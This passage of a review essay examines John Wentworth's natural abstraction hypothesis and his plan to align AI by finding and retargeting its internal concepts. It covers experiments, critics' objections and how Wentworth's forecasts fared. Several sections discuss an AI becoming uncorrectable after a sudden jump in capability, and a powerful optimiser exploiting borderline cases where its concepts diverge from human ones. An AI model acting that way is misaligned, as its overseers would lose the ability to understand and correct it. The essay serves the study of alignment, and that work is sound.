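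This is a serious problem for anyone who treats similarity between two language models as evidence about the world. It matters less for the comparisons between captions and pictures. There is almost no reason to expect an untrained language model and an untrained image model to place a caption and its picture among matching neighbours, so training must produce most of that agreement.

Other researchers have translated between the internal spaces of different models using only the shape of each space, without matched examples. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) extends this approach to brain recordings and recovers a space shared by different people. The result is impressive, but the shared design of human brains could explain it, as it could with babies learning words.

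Together, the caption experiments give the Universality Hypothesis moderate support, but they don't test Wentworth's formulas. Two networks could represent the same gears as similar because both store speed and temperature, even if neither stores the two as separate concepts. To test the formulas, someone would have to calculate the natural latents of some data and then look for those variables inside the networks.

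### Whose senses and whose goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share concepts because the minds themselves are alike, and that the world has little influence on which concepts they share. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Memory limits matter too, because a system that can store a separate rule for every situation doesn't need concepts.

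The post uses a game on a board of 36 black or white pixels to isolate the effect of goals. One player earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A second, otherwise identical player earns points for a white rim and a black centre. If both must use short programs, the first will probably come to represent "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "centre".

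The fullest reply in the discussion is that the environments must indeed be similar, but the senses and goals need not be. Humans can't see infrared, yet they found the concept useful once their science was good enough. Different goals should also lead to the same concepts as long as they require broad abilities, because reasoning without natural abstractions takes exponentially more computation or data. Narrower minds should use only some of those concepts. If broadly capable minds with different goals failed to converge on the same concepts, the hypothesis would be false.

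The pixel game is also a weak counterexample because its board starts in a random state. No pixel carries information about any other, so under Wentworth's mathematics the only natural abstraction would be a trivial constant. The game shows that goals can create concepts where the environment provides none, but it doesn't show what happens in an environment full of redundancy. One commenter added that if both players shared a board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

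The reply makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders can always say that a mind that lacks some concept isn't capable enough yet. Temperature is one of Wentworth's best examples, but a critic in another discussion pointed out that nobody in 1600 had a correct formal concept of it. If humans have existed for 200,000 years, they lacked one for 99.8% of that time. Defenders can answer that people converged on the concept once they did physics, but they would need a measure of capability that doesn't depend on which concepts a mind has.

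In early 2026, another critic accepted that AI systems converge and attributed this to their training data. People photograph and write about things that interest them, and their cameras are built to record the light that people can see. A network trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics or on the distribution of galaxies might form concepts with no human counterpart.

One answer is that a capable system trained on all of these data at once would still learn a single set of concepts. The critic doubts this, because physical theories for different scales often fail to merge smoothly, and because people would have collected all the data with their own instruments. The caption experiments can't settle the question, since their pictures and captions come from Wikipedia. If the critic is right, developers can rely on shared concepts only while they train AI on human material.

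### What a learner can find

One reviewer of the 2023 critique objected that a network may be unable to learn a natural abstraction even if the data contain it. The reviewer said that a claim about what all minds learn must address learning theory, which studies how many examples and how much computation a learner needs.

A reader of the 2025 update took the point further. Wentworth and Lorell had named singular learning theory as a probable foundation for their work on networks. In its basic form, this theory describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of the weights. Real networks start from one setting and improve it in small steps, so they find a complicated solution only if parts of it are useful on their own. The reader suspects that learning time grows exponentially with the size of the largest part the network has to find at once, but has not worked this out mathematically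 or tested it.

The reader's example, a parity problem, poses a difficulty for natural latents in particular. Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits, labeled by whether the number of ones in fifty secret positions is odd or even. That parity is an exact natural latent of the string and the label, because it can be computed from either one and they share no other information.

But a network that learns in small steps can't improve gradually here, because a rule with 49 of the fifty positions right predicts no better than a coin toss. There are also about 10^29 ways to choose fifty positions, too many to try one by one. A program can find the positions from slightly more than a hundred examples by treating them as linear equations. So two learners with the same data can end up with different concepts because they learn differently. Wentworth could reply that a capable enough mind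 would think of using algebra, but then the prediction would again depend on how capable the mind is.

The learning process also affects how a network stores what it learns. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes small image networks trained to recognise shape and colour while the size, orientation and background of the objects varied at random. It measured "abstraction" in a different sense from Wentworth's, roughly how cleanly the last layer separates the two properties. The separation was less clean in networks that started with larger random weights and cleaner in deeper networks. Neither factor appears in Wentworth's theorems.

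## Whether success would be enough, and whether it could come in time

### Reading a mind that keeps changing

Even if researchers learned to find natural abstractions inside a network, they would still have to recognise the same concepts after the AI had become far more capable. Soares singled out Wentworth's plan in 2022 because it tried to make that possible.

Soares expects an AI's abilities to broaden suddenly, and much of the improvement to come from outside its training. Something similar happened to humans when they began to accumulate technology through culture, far faster than their genes could change. Developers might then be unable to correct the AI through further training, and their tools for reading its thoughts might fail too. Soares imagines an observer who scans mammal brains throughout evolution and has learned, by the time of the primates, to decode what they see. Then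 one species invents language and topology, and the observer's methods are of little use for following its abstract reasoning.

If objective facts about the world determine which concepts are useful, a researcher might still be able to identify an AI's concepts after the AI changes how it thinks. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the piece, asked why Soares did not give Eric Drexler the same credit as Wentworth. Drexler hoped people could get by with narrow AI systems working together. Soares answered that Drexler was trying to get around the problem, while Wentworth was trying to solve it.

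He was praising the aim, but he thought Wentworth's guess was wrong, at least the part about understanding even an alien mind's concepts. He also saw identifying the concepts as only the first step towards directing an AI's motivations at one of them. In his view, interpretability could solve the whole problem only if the tools kept working after the jump in ability, they gave researchers a deep enough understanding to aim the AI, and the AI's design made aiming it easy. He was sceptical about each condition, and a theory of abstraction does little to meet the one about design.

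### Love, humour and the edges of a concept

Retargeting also works only if the AI's concepts include a good target. Wentworth gave only about a 10% chance that sharing concepts with humans would make alignment easy enough for ordinary training with rewards to succeed, but he did expect the AI to have these concepts. A reader of the 2025 update of *The Plan* thinks that love and humour depend on a human kind of mind, and so doubts that an AI would have the concepts that matter most.

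The reader adds that even if someone built those concepts into an AI's goals, its values would not develop as human values do, because how people revise their values as they learn and reflect also depends on how their minds work. The AI would therefore need an indirect target, such as "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The reader doubts that an AI would form this concept unless someone taught it, and can't see how anyone would then point its search there. The exception would be an AI built like a human mind, which Steven Byrnes researches. Another commenter replied that a shared design makes an AI more likely to have concepts of human values but no easier to point at them.

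Wentworth had already given a partial answer in 2022, when he stopped assuming that the target had to be human values. An AI with no simple concept of love might still have one of corrigibility, or of doing what its user means. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that interpretability would become easier even if AI shared only human concepts other than values, though "pointing" an AI at the right concept would then describe alignment less well. But an easier target does not solve the problem Soares cares about most, finding out where the AI is pointing after its abilities jump.

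Another objection, raised by a commenter in 2022, is that an AI may share the human concept of a tree and still disagree about whether a palm is one, and alignment may depend on cases like that. Wentworth answered that a natural abstraction is a cluster of similar things, summarised by quantities such as its average and spread, and not a definition that draws a boundary. The commenter replied that an AI still has to act one way or the other in borderline cases, and that training on different data will shift the cluster slightly.

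Borderline cases can be very common when things vary in many ways at once. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, 99.996% of the volume lies within the outermost 1% of the radius. This is a serious worry for the plan because a powerful optimiser may select the cases where its concept and the human one differ.

### Ten minutes or fifty years

Even with a perfect target, researchers need somewhere in the AI to write it. The critic who thinks that values are spread across a whole mind asks how anyone would retarget a person. In this thought experiment, the person's new goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture in number theory), print the proof on every planet in the galaxy, and then destroy all intelligent life there, including themselves. The person also gets tools for becoming more capable and advice on keeping the same values while using them. The critic considers the new goal simpler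 than human values, and plausibly more natural.

Someone editing a person's mind could make thoughts of number theory feel good. The person might then study a lot of mathematics, but would be very unlikely to kill everyone. The editor could instead plant the memory of a solemn promise. But few people, if any, would go to that extreme to keep a promise, and this one would conflict with all the person's other values. A person who discovered that the memory had been planted would probably stop feeling bound by the promise.

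The critic accepts that a much smaller edit could work. With perhaps a century of research, someone might be able to make a person work on a mathematical problem for ten minutes, as people sometimes do out of curiosity. But the person's habits, principles and other interests would then take over again. The first AI with general human-level abilities will probably have a search process that someone could redirect in this limited sense, but a search that accepts new tasks doesn't imply that the mind has a slot for its ultimate goal.

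Another commenter on the 2025 update defended retargeting. People can ask themselves what they would do if they had a different goal, and the plans they come up with are not much worse than their usual ones. So the ability to plan, at least over short periods, hardly depends on the goal. An edit that started this kind of hypothetical reasoning and kept it going indefinitely would redirect much of that ability. Minds also solve hard problems by turning them into easier ones, so their problem-solving machinery must already accept new targets all the time.

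The critic replied with a second example, a clever person who spends fifty years alone on an island with plenty of supplies. The critic asked whether a small edit at the start could make this person devote a significant share of that time to one hard problem in algebraic number theory. Solving it requires an open-ended habit of asking which questions are worth studying, because the way in may be a special case or a related problem. But that habit also leads the person to ask, "Why am I working on this?" Removing the habit would ruin the person as a mathematician, so the editor would have to keep it and make sure that the answer always supports continuing with the problem. False memories of a promised reward might do that, but offering a real reward would usually be simpler.

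After several hours' thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about edits towards well-defined research problems, if the editor could accept losing about 90% of the person's effort. Human values would still be a harder target, since the edit would have to keep working however the AI later changed. Developers could choose a limited task, such as copying human minds into computers, but they would have to use the AI while it was capable enough to do this and still under control. That might leave them only days. An AI that did a century's work in a month would do more than three years' work every day.

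The island example is better evidence about people than about AI. Nothing in evolution required human goals to be easy to replace, whereas developers could design an AI that stores its goal separately. But the plan has to work on whatever AI the leading companies build. Wentworth conceded in 2022 that retargeting makes fairly strong assumptions, which he thought researchers could probably relax. Any substitute for retargeting will still have to use knowledge of an AI's concepts to control what it does over years, and ten-minute search gives no assurance that this will work.

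### Two people and a gap to cross

The 2022 overview by Larsen and Lifland puts Wentworth's work under the heading "Selection Theorems", his name for results showing that pressures such as training or evolution favour systems with particular properties. Larsen describes two of these properties: the use of natural abstractions, and modularity, the tendency of complex systems to consist of fairly separate parts, as bodies consist of organs. He contrasts Wentworth, who starts from systems that already exist, with MIRI, whose researchers wrote down what they wanted from an agent and then looked for mathematics to match.

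Larsen called both lines of work promising. He found the natural abstraction hypothesis very plausible for physical objects, and thought a very strong version might also cover goals, if repeated interactions favour cooperation everywhere. But he worried that concepts depend heavily on a learner's surroundings, and that an AI's training may be nothing like a human upbringing. Lifland gave no opinion on Wentworth's work.

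Infra-Bayesianism, a related theory that Vanessa Kosoy works on, is a mathematical account of agents with imprecise probabilities. Larsen gave this type of theory less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time, assuming a median of about ten years, and was much more optimistic if there was longer. He gave no number for Wentworth's theory, which also has to connect with deep learning. It starts closer, because Wentworth works with trained networks and physical systems, but only about two people were working on it. The same overview credits OpenAI with 30 alignment researchers. A later survey of the field estimates that one to ten researchers work full-time on Wentworth's theory and lists mostly theoretical outputs, which suggests that the imbalance has not changed much.

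The 2024 update of *The Plan* describes the most direct attempt to cross the gap. Beginning in late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor that would change natural latents inside an image generator. If natural latents match human concepts, a user should be able to change one recognisable thing, such as the position of a person's head. They tried the easiest and crudest option at every step. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they now consider the project a pretty major mistake. It was about as successful as the earlier image experiment, which Wentworth had said worked quite well, but in that experiment he had accepted any natural-looking change.

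The editor was the closest anyone in the programme has come to testing the plan's last step, because moving a head, like that step, requires finding a concept inside a network and changing it. The test was rushed and could have failed for many reasons, so its failure is only weak evidence against the theory. Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable. Wentworth had hoped for a simulator that would automatically choose which summary quantities to track at each scale, which people now do by hand.

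Wentworth chose to work on image generators, so he would also have to show that his results carry over to language models. In the 2024 update, he calls the field's focus on language models a mistake, because pixels have a simpler relation than words do to physical things such as dogs. Commenters objected that text already comes divided into human concepts, and that general rules about how networks learn should hold for both kinds of model. Wentworth gave a good reason for starting with images when he replied that they make it easier to connect what is inside a network with what it represents in the world.

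### The forecasts

In the original version of *The Plan*, Wentworth estimated a median of 10 to 15 years until advanced AI and gave himself better than even odds of succeeding in time. Those odds relied on his prediction that alignment research would get past its basic confusion within about five years, by the end of 2026, and have a general roadmap and set of tools. He was less sure that anyone else would adopt them.

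A year later, Wentworth thought progress was slightly ahead of schedule. His private estimate had been eight years, about three for the core theory of agency and five for making it work in practice. He also gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

His claim that the core theory of abstraction was "80% nailed down" also dates from 2022. When a reader asked which articles covered the 80%, he named the Telephone theorem, the work on resampling, the proposed link to exponential families and a post on chaos. Within a year he thought the link to exponential families was probably false and had found a mistake in a proof about resampling. Chan, Lang and Jenner noted that no theorem yet implied any form of the convergence claim, and Wentworth had told the reader that this question was still open. By the end of 2023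 he had made natural latents the centre of the theory. The 80% figure was much too high, though some of the ideas behind it survived.

By the end of 2024 Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would settle on a shared approach, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. According to the 2024 update, he and Lorell needed to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. He considered this plausible because working with Lorell had already roughly tripled his productivity, and regular feedback from practical tests, which the image editor was supposed to start, might provide a similar gain.

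Wentworth mentions no such gain in the 2025 update, where he writes that they do not yet know what the next major piece of theory will look like. The part he had expected to take about three years is unfinished after four. For example, a physicist might learn from natural latents that temperature and volume belong in the laws of a gas, but not what the laws are. Natural latents also don't provide a way to fill in realistic detail for a small region from the summary alone.

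The forecasts also depended on other people. In the original plan, Wentworth expected engineers to apply his algorithms for finding abstractions to interpretability while he worked on other things. Without the algorithms, the engineers had nothing to apply. Nobody took up the proofs he had left for a mathematician until Chan, Lang and Jenner needed them for their critique. Jenner guessed that Wentworth's style of argument works for very few readers, and suggested that people with other styles write separate explanations. Soares thought too few people did this kind of work. Since 2024, Wentworth has assumed he and Lorell will have to do more themselves.

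The two harshest readers of the 2025 update blame the method. One accuses Wentworth of jumping from a few examples to the most general principles, a mistake Francis Bacon found in the followers of Aristotle. This reader thinks natural latents lump together particular objects, such as one tree, and categories, such as trees in general, a distinction that linguists teach in introductory courses. The reader would instead study individual words in detail and generalise slowly. However, this reader had not followed Wentworth's work closely since mid-2024.

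The other reader compares looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on a great many separate ideas. This reader estimates that at least 10,000 people in history have contributed about as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell have. The first reader strongly disagrees with that number.

Wentworth responds to the charge of too few examples by saying that he gets feedback from checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems. Simple cases can be enough if the theory also works on complicated ones. The work on images and fluids was meant to show that it does, but so far it hasn't.

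### Cheap proofs and scarce understanding

Wentworth's estimate of the time remaining has become less certain. In the 2024 update, he thought the excitement about new reasoning models was probably overblown. If so, he expected a slump in AI within about a year, and roughly ten years until AI could improve itself in broad ways. If not, he expected such AI in two to three years. In 2021 he had planned to switch to putting together the best available alignment scheme when 18 to 24 months remained. In the 2025 update, he plans to keep working on the foundations until "very late in the game". He argues that if time is short, people will have to hand some of the research to AI, and will need enough understanding to tell real progress from "slop".

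AI that can easily produce proofs could still remove one of the programme's delays by checking Wentworth's sketches soon after he writes them. It might have found the flaw in the resampling proof or a counterexample to the exponential-family link before he built on them. But a correct proof does not show whether its definitions capture what people mean by a concept, and he is stuck on finding the right definitions. Wentworth can use AI to discard bad definitions faster, but he still has to recognise a good one. If AI learns to do that for him, he will need some other way to check its judgement, possibly before he has finished the theory.
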